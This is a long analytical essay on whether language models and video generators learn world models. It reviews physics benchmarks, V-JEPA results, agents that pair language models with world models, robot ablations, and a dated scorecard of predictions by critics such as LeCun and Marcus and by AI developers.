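Real generators train on far more varied videos than these, so it matters how they do on real scenes. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 physical experiments twice each from three angles. In one experiment, a row of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck standing in the middle. Their test, Physics-IQ, gives a generator a description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome, along with either the first three seconds of the video or only the last frame of those three seconds. The generator then has to produce the next five seconds.

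Three of the four measures compare where things move. The simplest divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. If each video has movement in 100 pixels and 50 of these coincide, the result is 50/150, or one third. Another measure also considers when the movement happens, a third considers how much of it there is, and the fourth compares the pixels' colours. The researchers combine the four into a score and scale it so that the second filming of the same experiment would score 100. This allows for some of the unpredictable detail that LeCun worries about, since two real splashes don't match exactly.

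The best of eight models, with a score of 29.5, was a version of Google's VideoPoet that saw the full three seconds. The version that saw a single frame scored 20.3, and Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8. Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When Motamed and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, where guessing would give 50%, and 86.9% of the time for one version of Google's Lumiere.

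Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism and physical understanding are unrelated. The correlation between them was −0.46, not statistically significant. But with only eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.7 to reach significance, so this result can't rule out a substantial relationship in either direction. The individual videos are more convincing. In one experiment, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. Every frame of Runway's continuation looks realistic, but a candle appears from nowhere as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it.

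Sora also scored low partly because it often cut to another shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the measures treat any change in the picture as movement. Motamed and colleagues expected its score to improve substantially if a later version followed this instruction.

### Sora 2 and the corrected test

OpenAI released Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025 and reported Physics-IQ scores among its evidence of better physics. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tested Sora 2 several times with the test's original descriptions. The model scored 42.8 in October 2025, more than four times the original Sora's score, but only 13.5 in December and an average of 12.7 over four runs in April 2026. The October score comes from a single run, but the later runs differed by only about a point, so chance probably doesn't explain the drop. OpenAI may have changed the model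 or the software around it. The error in the pixels' colours rose about eightfold, which would fit a return of the unwanted camera movement.

Rädsch and colleagues also found faults in the test. Of its 198 descriptions, 69 were unclear or wrong. One described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but only the brush rotated. Some films contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The researchers corrected these faults and changed the scoring so that each video counts equally. They also rewrote the descriptions in the format each model's developer recommends, with a clearer instruction to keep the camera still. The table gives the scores of six generators before and after all these changes. Each generator received one frame and a description.

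| Generator | Developer | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | xAI | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Tencent | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | Alibaba | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | Nvidia | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | OpenAI | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | Pruna AI | 22.5 | 25.3 |

Better descriptions alone roughly doubled Sora 2's score under the original scoring, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely because the camera moved less. A low Physics-IQ score is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know physics, unless the tester has ruled out causes such as wording and camera movement. Still, all six generators score far below 100 on the corrected test, and camera movement can't explain the whole gap.

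A correct prediction can also score badly. If a bottle could plausibly either bounce or break, a generator that shows it bouncing will lose points when the filmed bottle broke. Other tests avoid this by judging whether a video is plausible. *WorldModelBench* (2025), for example, gives a video one point for each of five laws it obeys, including that solid objects don't pass through one another and that unsupported objects don't float. But this approach gives credit for a plausible video even if it shows the wrong outcome, and it can't measure how far a video departs from the correct motion.

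The most favourable claims about generators concern Google's Veo 3. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that video models are "zero-shot learners and reasoners", meaning that they can do tasks nobody trained them for. Three of these researchers had also worked on Physics-IQ. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) gives the example of a Veo 3 video in which a basketball bounces down a staircase, obeying gravity, conserving momentum and changing shape as it hits each step. This is impressive, but bouncing balls are common in videos, so it is a less demanding test than a duck among dominoes. The prompt also mentions the bouncing. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that it can be unclear whether a generated apple falls because the model understands the scene or because the prompt described the fall.

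### Surprise at impossible events

A JEPA doesn't produce a video, so Physics-IQ can't score it. Researchers instead use a method from the study of infants, who look longer at events that seem impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied it to V-JEPA, a JEPA trained to predict the representation of hidden parts of videos. As V-JEPA watches a video, it predicts the representation of the next frames. The distance between this prediction and the representation of what actually appears measures its surprise:

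surprise = ‖predicted representation − actual representation‖.

The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of nearly identical videos, one physically possible and one impossible, and counted it as correct if its prediction error was higher for the impossible one. Guessing would be right half the time. V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on a set of videos called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts missing pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL.

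The IntPhys result is very favorable to LeCun, one of the paper's co-authors, but the comparison isn't a clean test of his premise. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 had trained on different videos. The language models produce only text, so the researchers asked them which video was impossible instead of measuring their surprise. Both language models date from 2024, so their scores provide little evidence about the multimodal models of 2026. Garrido and colleagues also say their results don't mean that pixel predictors or language models can't learn intuitive physics.

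V-JEPA's successes were uneven too. When the researchers tested separate abilities in a smaller version, it was clearly better than untrained networks at detecting when objects vanished or changed shape. In GRASP, it also detected when objects defied gravity or lacked support. But it showed no significant gain on collisions, or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. It had learned something about how the dropped bottle falls, but not reliably what should happen when it reaches the floor. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to track such events.

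A newer test, IntPhys 2, is much harder. It adds moving shadows, more natural obstacles and, in some videos, a moving camera. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether the kind of training video matters. They trained a V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months, and compared it with three existing models.

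| Model | What it predicts | Training video | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | SAYCam | 50% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 1.73 million hours from several collections | 52% |
| VideoMAE | Pixels | SAYCam | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Representations | 128 hours of online tutorials | 54% |
| People | | | 96% |

All four models scored at or barely above chance. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 3,600 times as much video as the children's cameras recorded, so it is unlikely that these systems merely need more of the same kind of data. In Paris, LeCun said that his company's video models already detect when something impossible happens on screen. Published JEPAs do this in the simple scenes of IntPhys but hardly at all in the more realistic ones of IntPhys 2.

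The scoring method may miss some of what a model has learned. Su and colleagues found that a model's prediction error followed almost the same course in the possible and impossible versions of a video, so small random differences could decide the answer. A moving camera or a shadow can also cause errors unrelated to the impossible event. These errors are a problem for LeCun's proposal, however, because a good abstract representation is supposed to leave out such distractions.

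The poor result with SAYCam doesn't show that a child's visual experience is insufficient for learning physics, because the recordings amount to only about 3% of the 16,000 hours that LeCun says a four-year-old has been awake, and they are divided among three children. Su and colleagues suggest that the network lacked action. A child who pushes a cup off a table knows what she did and sees the result, while a network trained on the recording has to infer which movements were hers. LeCun would agree that a world model needs actions as input, but IntPhys 2 provides little support for his claim that a system can learn much of its physics just by watching.

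### Pixels against representations on equal terms

The two SAYCam models come closest to a fair comparison of LeCun's objective with the one he rejects, because they trained on the same recordings. The pixel predictor scored slightly higher, at 53% to 50%, but both scores are too close to chance to show that either objective is better. Su and colleagues also did not report matching the computation used in training. V-JEPA beat VideoMAEv2 by a large margin on IntPhys, but the two models trained on different data. None of these studies holds data, model size and computation equal.

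A better experiment would train a JEPA, a pixel predictor and a diffusion model of the same size on the same videos, using the same amount of compute. Researchers could test them on both versions of IntPhys, since the older one is easy enough to reveal differences. They could also train all three on Kang and colleagues' simulated balls and use a probe to read each model's predicted speeds. If only the JEPA got the speeds right outside the training range, that would be strong evidence for LeCun's fifth premise. If all three failed, the cause would more likely be the data or something the networks share.

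The best indirect evidence so far for predicting representations is that doing so can improve a generator. Rädsch and colleagues report that the highest score on the original Physics-IQ test is 62.6, about twice what most current generators achieve alone. Jianhao Yuan and colleagues (2026) achieved this score by using a latent world model, which predicts representations, to make a generator's videos more physically plausible as it produces them. This suggests the world model has information about physics that the generator doesn't fully use by itself. But the generator still has to draw the correct outcome, so it must be able to produce much better physics than it usually does.

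## Systems that combine language models with world models

Many developers combine language prediction with world models instead of choosing between them. A language model can describe the likely result of an action, write a program that simulates it, or be trained to predict it. Developers also connect language models to separate visual world models, and train single networks on text, images and robot movements. To measure how much each part of a system contributes, researchers use ablations, in which they remove one part and test the rest.

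### Imagining a web page before clicking

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced RAP, one of the methods in the PlanU comparison. RAP uses a language model to predict the outcomes of moves. It searches those outcomes for a plan using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applied the idea to agents that use websites. Like LeCun, they were concerned about actions that can't be undone, such as submitting an order. Their system, WebDreamer, works as follows:

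1. GPT-4o looks at the page, proposes several actions and discards the irrelevant ones.
2. A language model acting as the world model describes how the page would change after each action.
3. GPT-4o scores each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several scores.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score and repeats the process on the new page.

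With GPT-4o as both the agent and the world model, WebDreamer completed 23.6% of tasks on the VisualWebArena test, compared with 17.6% for a reactive agent that worked without simulation. On two tests with real websites, success rose from 26% to 37% and from 20.2% to 25%, though the second gain amounts to only five tasks out of 104. Most of the gain disappeared when GPT-4o scored the proposed actions directly, without simulating their results. An agent that tried actions on the actual site and then reset it did slightly better on VisualWebArena, at 26.2%, but it took about ten times as long as the reactive agent, while WebDreamer took two to three times as long.

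WebDreamer's performance depended on the quality of its world model's predictions. With a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as the world model, it did slightly worse than the reactive agent on two of the three tests. Training the small model on 3.1 million web interactions brought its performance close to GPT-4o's. Looking two or three steps ahead helped less than looking one step ahead, because the system simulated clicks on things that weren't on the page it had predicted.

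Newer models seem to gain less from this design. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without world models in two text simulations, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, using two language models and two styles of agent, giving eight comparisons. One earlier type of world model lowered the success rate in all eight, and another lowered it in seven. The paper's own system, WorldEvolver, stores the results of past actions, writes rules based on its mistaken predictions, and shows the agent only its high-confidence predictions. It raised the average success rate of Gemma 4, a fairly small open model, from 34.2% to 39.0%. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini averaged 56.2% without WorldEvolver and 56.1% with it.

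Better predictions did not reliably lead to better decisions. In ALFWorld, WorldEvolver increased the share of Gemma's predictions that were exactly right from 3.6% to 52.9%, but raised Gemma's success rate by only about two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini can already infer most effects of its actions without help. They also note that an agent can often recover from a wrong prediction once it sees the result. Prediction should therefore help more in tasks where mistakes can't be undone.

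Even perfect predictions may not help an agent that uses them badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the copy available. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and requiring agents to simulate first didn't reliably help. Since the copy made no mistakes, the problem was how the agents used it. LeCun's design avoids this problem because its planner compares predicted costs directly, without having to decide whether to consult the world model or how to interpret its predictions.

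### A language model that writes the simulator

A language model can also write a world model as a computer program and leave the predicting to the program. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, developed such a system at Google DeepMind. When it meets a new game, it goes through four steps:

1. It plays a few games with random moves and records them.
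2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules in English, together with five recorded games, and writes a Python program that lists the legal moves and computes their results.
3. The system checks the program against the recorded games and sends any errors back to Gemini, which revises the code until it passes or the system runs out of attempts.
4. During play, Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,000 simulations in the program before each move.

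For games with hidden information, Gemini also writes code that estimates what the player can't see, such as an opponent's cards. The researchers tested the system on ten games, four of which they invented so that Gemini could not know them. In nine of the ten, the system played as well as or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did when it chose moves itself. In the five games without hidden information, the system played about as well as the same search did when given the true rules.

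Its weakest program was for gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. After 500 calls to Gemini, the program still got between a fifth and a quarter of the test transitions wrong. The system was competitive in that game mainly because Gemini played so badly on its own. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the world model, since the search could examine 1,000 simulated games per move and Gemini could not.

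*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in noughts and crosses and Connect Four, but found that a program that predicts random games accurately can still be inadequate for playing well. In chess, for example, a program that left out pawn promotion might pass most tests on short random games and then lose endgames.

Like a chess engine, these programs are action-conditioned world models, but a language model wrote them instead of a human programmer. People still had to describe the rules in English. An earlier system, WorldCoder, comes closer to learning a world on its own, because its language model writes and revises programs to explain what it has observed. Such programs suit worlds with exact rules, so a kitchen would be much harder to model than a board game. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges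 that everything that happens in an environment is often hard to capture in code.

### Learning to predict the results of its own actions

Instead of consulting a separate simulator, an agent can learn to predict the effects of its actions as part of its own training. Zhu explains why this needs no new kind of objective. Let h be what the agent has seen and done so far, g its task, a its next action and o′ what it will observe afterwards. Then

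p(a, o′ | h, g) = p(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g).

If developers write an agent's history as a sequence of observations and actions, ordinary next-token prediction trains both a policy, which chooses actions, and an action-conditioned world model, which predicts the observations that follow them.

Qian and colleagues cite a code world model that uses this approach to predict what a program will do before giving an answer. A related method, "early experience", trains agents on the observed results of their own actions. According to *Internalizing the Future* (2026), such methods can improve an agent's behaviour without a separate simulator, which would add computation and might not match the agent's policy.

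This design doesn't clearly support either side of the dispute. The network is a language model with a language model's objective, but it learns about actions from interaction, not from text that people wrote. Success would be evidence against the claim that token prediction can't produce a useful world model, though it wouldn't show that ordinary text is enough to produce one.

Learning to choose actions may in turn improve a model's predictions. In *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026), a network that learned both to predict video and to choose actions predicted the results of given actions better than a network with the same architecture that learned only to predict video from given actions. This fits Dupoux and colleagues' view that learning by observation and learning by action support each other.

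### Robots that predict as well as act

A vision-language-action model usually starts as a language model that can also process images. Developers then train it on recordings of robots to turn a camera image and an instruction into movements. Each example contains little information about movement, since seven numbers can describe what a robot arm and its gripper should do next. An image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, so a network that also has to predict the next image, or a representation of it, has much more to learn from the same recording.

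*JEPA-WAM* (2026) adds LeCun's kind of visual prediction to such a robot model. Its network learns to predict representations produced by a separately trained V-JEPA. Even within LeCun's approach, the choice of what to predict affected the model's success on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with changes in lighting, camera position and layout. The model succeeded 79.2% of the time when the network predicted V-JEPA's joint encoding of the present and future images, 77.3% when it predicted the future image's representation alone, and 70.9% when it predicted the difference between separate encodings of the two images.

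Other studies removed or disabled the predictive part of a robot model. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) removed the world model but kept the same training data. *Juno* (2026) removed the step that fuses image information with the part that predicts the future. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) stopped training its network to predict video, and *MoWAM* (2026) froze the parameters of a pretrained video generator inside the robot model.

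| Study | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PLaW-VLA*, easier tasks | World model removed | 97.4% | 96.1% |
| *PLaW-VLA*, harder tasks | World model removed | 72.7% | 65.5% |
| *Juno* | Fusion step removed | 68.5% | 53.9% |
| *Juno* | Fusion step and prediction branch removed | 68.5% | 60.4% |
| *The Right Future for Action* | Video-prediction objective removed | 87.3% | 64.6% |
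| *MoWAM* | Video generator frozen | 76.0% | 33.1% |

The result from *PLaW-VLA* is the clearest evidence that a world model helps, because extra data can't explain it. Most of the gain on the harder tasks came from the prediction objective, since removing only that objective eliminated 5.1 of the 7.2 points gained. *Juno* shows that a badly connected predictor can be worse than none. The large drop in *MoWAM* is harder to interpret, because freezing the generator also kept it from adapting to the robot's tasks in other ways.

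The network in *The Right Future for Action* also learned to predict representations from V-JEPA 2. LeCun's fifth premise implies that predicting these representations should make generating video unnecessary, yet removing the video objective lowered performance by 22.7 points. However, the robot's actions depended on the internal states of a network designed to predict video, so it may have needed the video objective more than a system designed around a JEPA would.

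Prediction can also help without planning. Zhu describes Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video during training but chooses actions without predicting future frames. It performs about as well as systems that generate future frames as they act. Learning to predict video seems to help by improving the system's representations, whereas LeCun proposes using predictions to compare imagined futures. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that real-world evidence for this is still limited.

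### What success would prove

If robots need language pretraining, language models are not a dead end. None of the robot ablations above tests this, because they remove the predictive part and keep the language model. Researchers would have to train the same robot model with and without pretraining on text. They would also need to specify goals with pictures, since a robot that had never learned language would fail at "put the cup in the sink" because it didn't understand the instruction. If pretraining on text still helped, the robot would have gained something useful for acting beyond the ability to follow instructions. But the benefit might only reflect the present shortage of robot data, so it wouldn't prove that robots will always need text.

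The code world models provide better evidence on this point. The system needed Gemini to produce the program it searched, so language pretraining was essential. But Gemini played worse without the search, which counts against the claim that text prediction is sufficient. However, a world model that makes up for a weakness of today's language models may become unnecessary as they improve, at least in worlds that words or code can describe. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, the later Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed classical planners without any external search, and GPT-5.4-mini gained nothing on average from WorldEvolver.

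### What LeCun and the laboratories say

LeCun sees some role for language models, though none of the modules in his 2022 design is one. He told Fridman that they could write the upper levels of a plan if they had learned from similar plans, and his comparison with the brain's language areas suggests that they could also turn thoughts into words. He objects to language models as the route to human-level intelligence, but not as products. He wants AI assistants to be widely available, and argues that people need an open model on which they can build assistants for their own languages and cultures. Observer reports that he is chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which aims to build a shared AI model without requiring contributors to give up control of their data.

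Google DeepMind works on both approaches, developing the Gemini models and the virtual worlds of Genie 3. Lehrach and colleagues say their method shifts the language model's job "from producing a good policy to producing a good world model". They hope to extend it to open-ended games with text and images, and to agents that keep improving their world model as they play. They treat the two approaches as complementary, though this is one research group's view of one method, not a statement of company strategy. OpenAI presented Sora as a step towards simulating the physical world while it continued to develop language models.

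Developers who combine the two approaches must still decide where the planning should happen. Zhu notes that many predictive robot models predict only a short way ahead, while language models can break down long tasks and compare strategies. Researchers have begun using GPT-6 Astra and Claude to control robots. Zhu leaves open whether such systems should reason in words, explicit physical states, learned representations, or some combination, while LeCun would choose learned representations.

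## Predictions by critics and defenders, and how they have turned out

LeCun has predicted since at least 2022 that language models would fail at particular things, and his opponents have predicted for about as long that the models would succeed. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check.

The table below includes only dated statements by the critics and defenders themselves. It leaves out second-hand forecasts. For example, CafeF's Vietnamese article *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* reports that Meta's head of AI expects superintelligence to surpass people in a little over a year.

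Each statement also needs a test that it could fail. If the speaker gave none, the table uses the most natural reading of the statement. Claims that use "never" or "cannot" have no deadline, so the table treats them as predictions for late 2026, and those that have held up could still fail later. A prediction applies to the kind of system the speaker described at the time, even if the speaker has since changed which systems it covers.

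| Speaker and date | Prediction | Correct if | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critics** | | | |
| Gary Marcus, 2019 | Language models make silly mistakes because they lack world models | No test given | Too vague |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table it is on | Text-only models get this wrong | Failed |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | AI will manage at most two of five listed tasks in 2029 | It fails at three or more | Still open |
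| Yann LeCun, March 2023 | No sensible person will use autoregressive models in five years | Leading systems no longer generate token by token in March 2028 | Still open |
| Yann LeCun, March 2024 | Autoregressive models are not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools | They still do these things badly | Failed |
| Yann LeCun, March 2024 | Autoregressive models cannot be made factual | The best models are still unreliable about facts | Borne out |
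| Yann LeCun, March 2024 | There is no car that drives itself everywhere and no robot that clears a table like a ten-year-old | Neither exists yet | Borne out |
| Yann LeCun, April 2026 | Human-level AI will take more than five years | None exists in April 2031 | Still open |
| **Defenders** | | | |
| Scott Alexander (blogger), 2022 | Larger models will stop making GPT-2's mistakes | Later models answer such questions correctly | Borne out |
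| Ilya Sutskever, March 2023 | Predicting text well enough requires understanding the reality behind it | No test given | Too vague |
| OpenAI, February 2024 | Scaling up video models is a promising way to build simulators of the physical world | Generators predict unfamiliar physical events accurately | Still open |
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 | It outperforms people at nearly everything by then | Failed |
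| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than all people combined by 2029 | It outperforms humanity's joint efforts by then | Still open |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), September 2024 | Superintelligence is possible in "a few thousand days" | No outcome would refute it | Too vague |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), October 2024 | Powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 | No outcome would refute it | Too vague |
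| Greg Brockman (OpenAI), September 2026 | People will date the creation of AGI to about now | No definition given | Too vague |

A different selection would give different totals, so the verdicts are more useful one at a time.

### The object on the table

In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun described pushing a table with an object on it. Everyone knows that the object will move too, but he believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn it. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3.5, a text-only model, which answered the question correctly when users asked it.

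LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone had written the fact down, but a model can infer such facts from sentences that take them for granted.

LeCun could reply that one correct answer doesn't show a grasp of physics. The object moves with the table only if friction can accelerate it as fast as the table accelerates. The limit is μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.3, the object slides when the table accelerates at more than about 3 metres per second squared. A better test would vary the push and the surface, and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. Recent models' training data may also include LeCun's interview.

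Marcus had made a similar argument in 2019 based on GPT-2's mistakes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Scott Alexander asked an advanced version of GPT-3 the same questions, and similar new ones in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand. The newer model could answer questions that GPT-2 had gotten wrong, so Alexander was right about these mistakes.

In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, written more than three years after his original criticism, Marcus replied that the models still got easy word problems wrong, even after an update meant to improve their mathematics. He still considered the lack of world models their central flaw. He also complained that LeCun, who had once accused him of fighting a rearguard battle, was now making the same points without citing him. Marcus granted that many individual mistakes had disappeared, but he didn't say how many would have to go before he gave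 up the diagnosis. His 2022 prediction is much better because it specified what would prove him wrong. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029, including cooking competently in any kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and agreed that he would lose if AI managed three.

### LeCun's list of weaknesses

LeCun's March 2024 list fairly described the models of the time, but it failed as a prediction for late 2026. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more planning tasks than the best classical planner.

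LeCun no longer disputes the progress in mathematics. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald article, reports his view that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, while most real-world information is much harder to predict. He gave this explanation after the results were known. In the 2022 interview, he suggested not worrying about high-level reasoning until machines could do what cats do. Although this was research advice rather than a forecast, someone who took it would have expected machines to load a dishwasher before they could prove theorems.

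His doubts about facts have held up better. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall and hallucination, which is scored from −100 to +100. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54. This shows that the best models are still unreliable, though not that they can't become reliable.

The March 2023 prediction is the riskiest of LeCun's forecasts because it has a deadline. With about 16 months left, the leading language models still generate one token after another, so he will probably be wrong. He has repeated the general idea in a form that is harder to test. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, in his slides for a September 2025 seminar he again called autoregressive language models "doomed" and told people interested in human-level AI not to work on them.

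### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, all of which people can solve. The player gets no instructions and has to discover by experiment what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. This makes it one of the few tests that require a system to learn a model of how an unfamiliar world responds to its actions.

Early results fit the critics' predictions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. After studying 160 replays and the models' written reasoning, ARC Prize named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model recognised the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the game worked.

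In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two harnesses, which are programs that connect the model to the game and determine what it can retain between moves. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

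| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness and made almost no difference with the adapter. A model that keeps its earlier reasoning probably has less to work out again at each move. This would also explain why, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens where both harnesses solved the same game at the same level of effort.

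The right score depends on the question. A comparison between companies needs the same harness for every model. The Next Web points out that many reports, including its own, exaggerated the progress by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. But to find out whether a system built on a language model can learn unfamiliar games at all, it makes sense to let it remember its reasoning, as people do. OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness held GPT-5.6 Sol back. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning.

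Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which counts against the idea that it succeeded by blind trial and error. ARC Prize observed that it turned the games into "compact symbolic world models", writing their mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand for tracking the state and planning. Astra, a descendant of GPT-2, produced models that resemble the explicit ones Marcus says language models lack.

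The result doesn't refute any prediction by LeCun. When Fridman asked him in 2022 about François Chollet's test of general intelligence, which developed into the ARC-AGI series, LeCun said it was too remote from his concerns to be relevant in the short term. The games are also small worlds with exact rules, so they are more like mathematics than like a physical setting such as a kitchen. But Astra's result is strong evidence against the broader claim that a system built on a language model can't learn how a new environment responds to its actions.

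### Dates for general AI

Musk's prediction for 2025 failed on any ordinary meaning of "smarter". In 2026, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on games that people can solve. OpenAI says a better harness tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but the same gain would still have left both models below 2%.

Altman's "few thousand days" would end in March 2030 if he meant 2,000 and in December 2032 if he meant 3,000, but he said only that this was possible and that it might take longer. Amodei hedged his date of 2026 in the same way in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, although he described the goal much more precisely. He defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work by itself on tasks that take people days or weeks. Many copies would form "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It doesn't need a body, so the lack of household robots doesn't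 count against the forecast. His prediction would have been one of the more useful ones on either side if he had given a probability for 2026.

In June 2026, Observer reports, LeCun borrowed Amodei's phrase to tell the VivaTech audience that there would be no country of geniuses in a data centre "next year". Amodei's definition could be used to check this prediction at the end of 2027, though METR would first need to add longer tasks to its tests.

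LeCun is also cautious about his own approach. Brown University quotes him as saying that within five years, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced that they are on a good path to human intelligence. In 2022 he called learning predictive models of the real world the big challenge for the next decade. Neither statement gives a date by which world models will outperform language models at anything, so his claims for world models are harder to check than his criticism of language models.

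At the launch of Astra, Brockman said that in a couple of years people might look back and decide that AGI was created around 2026, possibly with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Greg Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested. But the foundation says that saturating its benchmark doesn't prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra would have to learn to drive and cook to meet that definition.

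### What counts as a language model

Whether LeCun's 2024 list failed depends on which systems count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separates "Base LLMs", which answer without extended reasoning, from "Reasoning Systems". If only base LLMs count, the list still looks accurate, since GPT-4.1, a base LLM, did badly on Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests.

But the list was about autoregressive models, which include reasoning models. In the same slides, LeCun says tokens may represent image patches or segments of speech, so models that take in images count too. He can fairly claim that developers had to add something to pretraining, as he expected, but not that his prediction held.

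He has also narrowed his claim about cars. In 2022, he said that the inefficiency of present learning methods was "why we don't have self driving cars". By 2024, he was saying that we lacked cars with unlimited Level 5 autonomy, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. Driverless cars now operate on public roads, which contradicts the 2022 claim but not the later one.

Defenders, by contrast, credit text prediction with what reinforcement learning, images and software added. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", according to The Next Web. That setting affects only how much the finished model reasons before it acts. It doesn't undo the training that taught the model to act well, so the score can't be credited to prediction alone. Alexander's test has a similar weakness if the advanced version of GPT-3 had received training from human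 feedback, because it would then differ from GPT-2 in more than size.

Sutskever's claim has become hard to test because the leading developers didn't stop at text prediction, so their products can't show how far text prediction alone would have gone. A developer could provide much better evidence by publishing one large model's scores after pretraining on text, after training on images, and after reinforcement learning. If most of the ability to learn new games were present after the first stage, that would support Sutskever. If it appeared only after reinforcement learning, that would support LeCun's narrower claim about pure language models, though not his claim that developers need a different architecture.

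### What researchers expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, so LeCun's view that present designs need more than scale had wide support among them.

Some researchers at AI companies also have doubts. In a paper cited by IT之家, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. He thinks AI systems need to run embodied simulations in virtual environments to develop physical intuition before they derive a formula or write code.

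The survey is a weaker guide to opinion in late 2026, since it came out about 18 months before Astra. "Current approaches" is also as ambiguous as "LLM". Reasoning models were then only a few months old, so some respondents may have been thinking of them and others of ordinary chatbots. Someone who expected new kinds of reinforcement learning to lead to AGI could have given the same answer as someone who agreed with LeCun. A more informative question would be whether a model trained on text, images and its own actions could reach human-level intelligence with enough computing power, or whether it would also need a separately trained world model.
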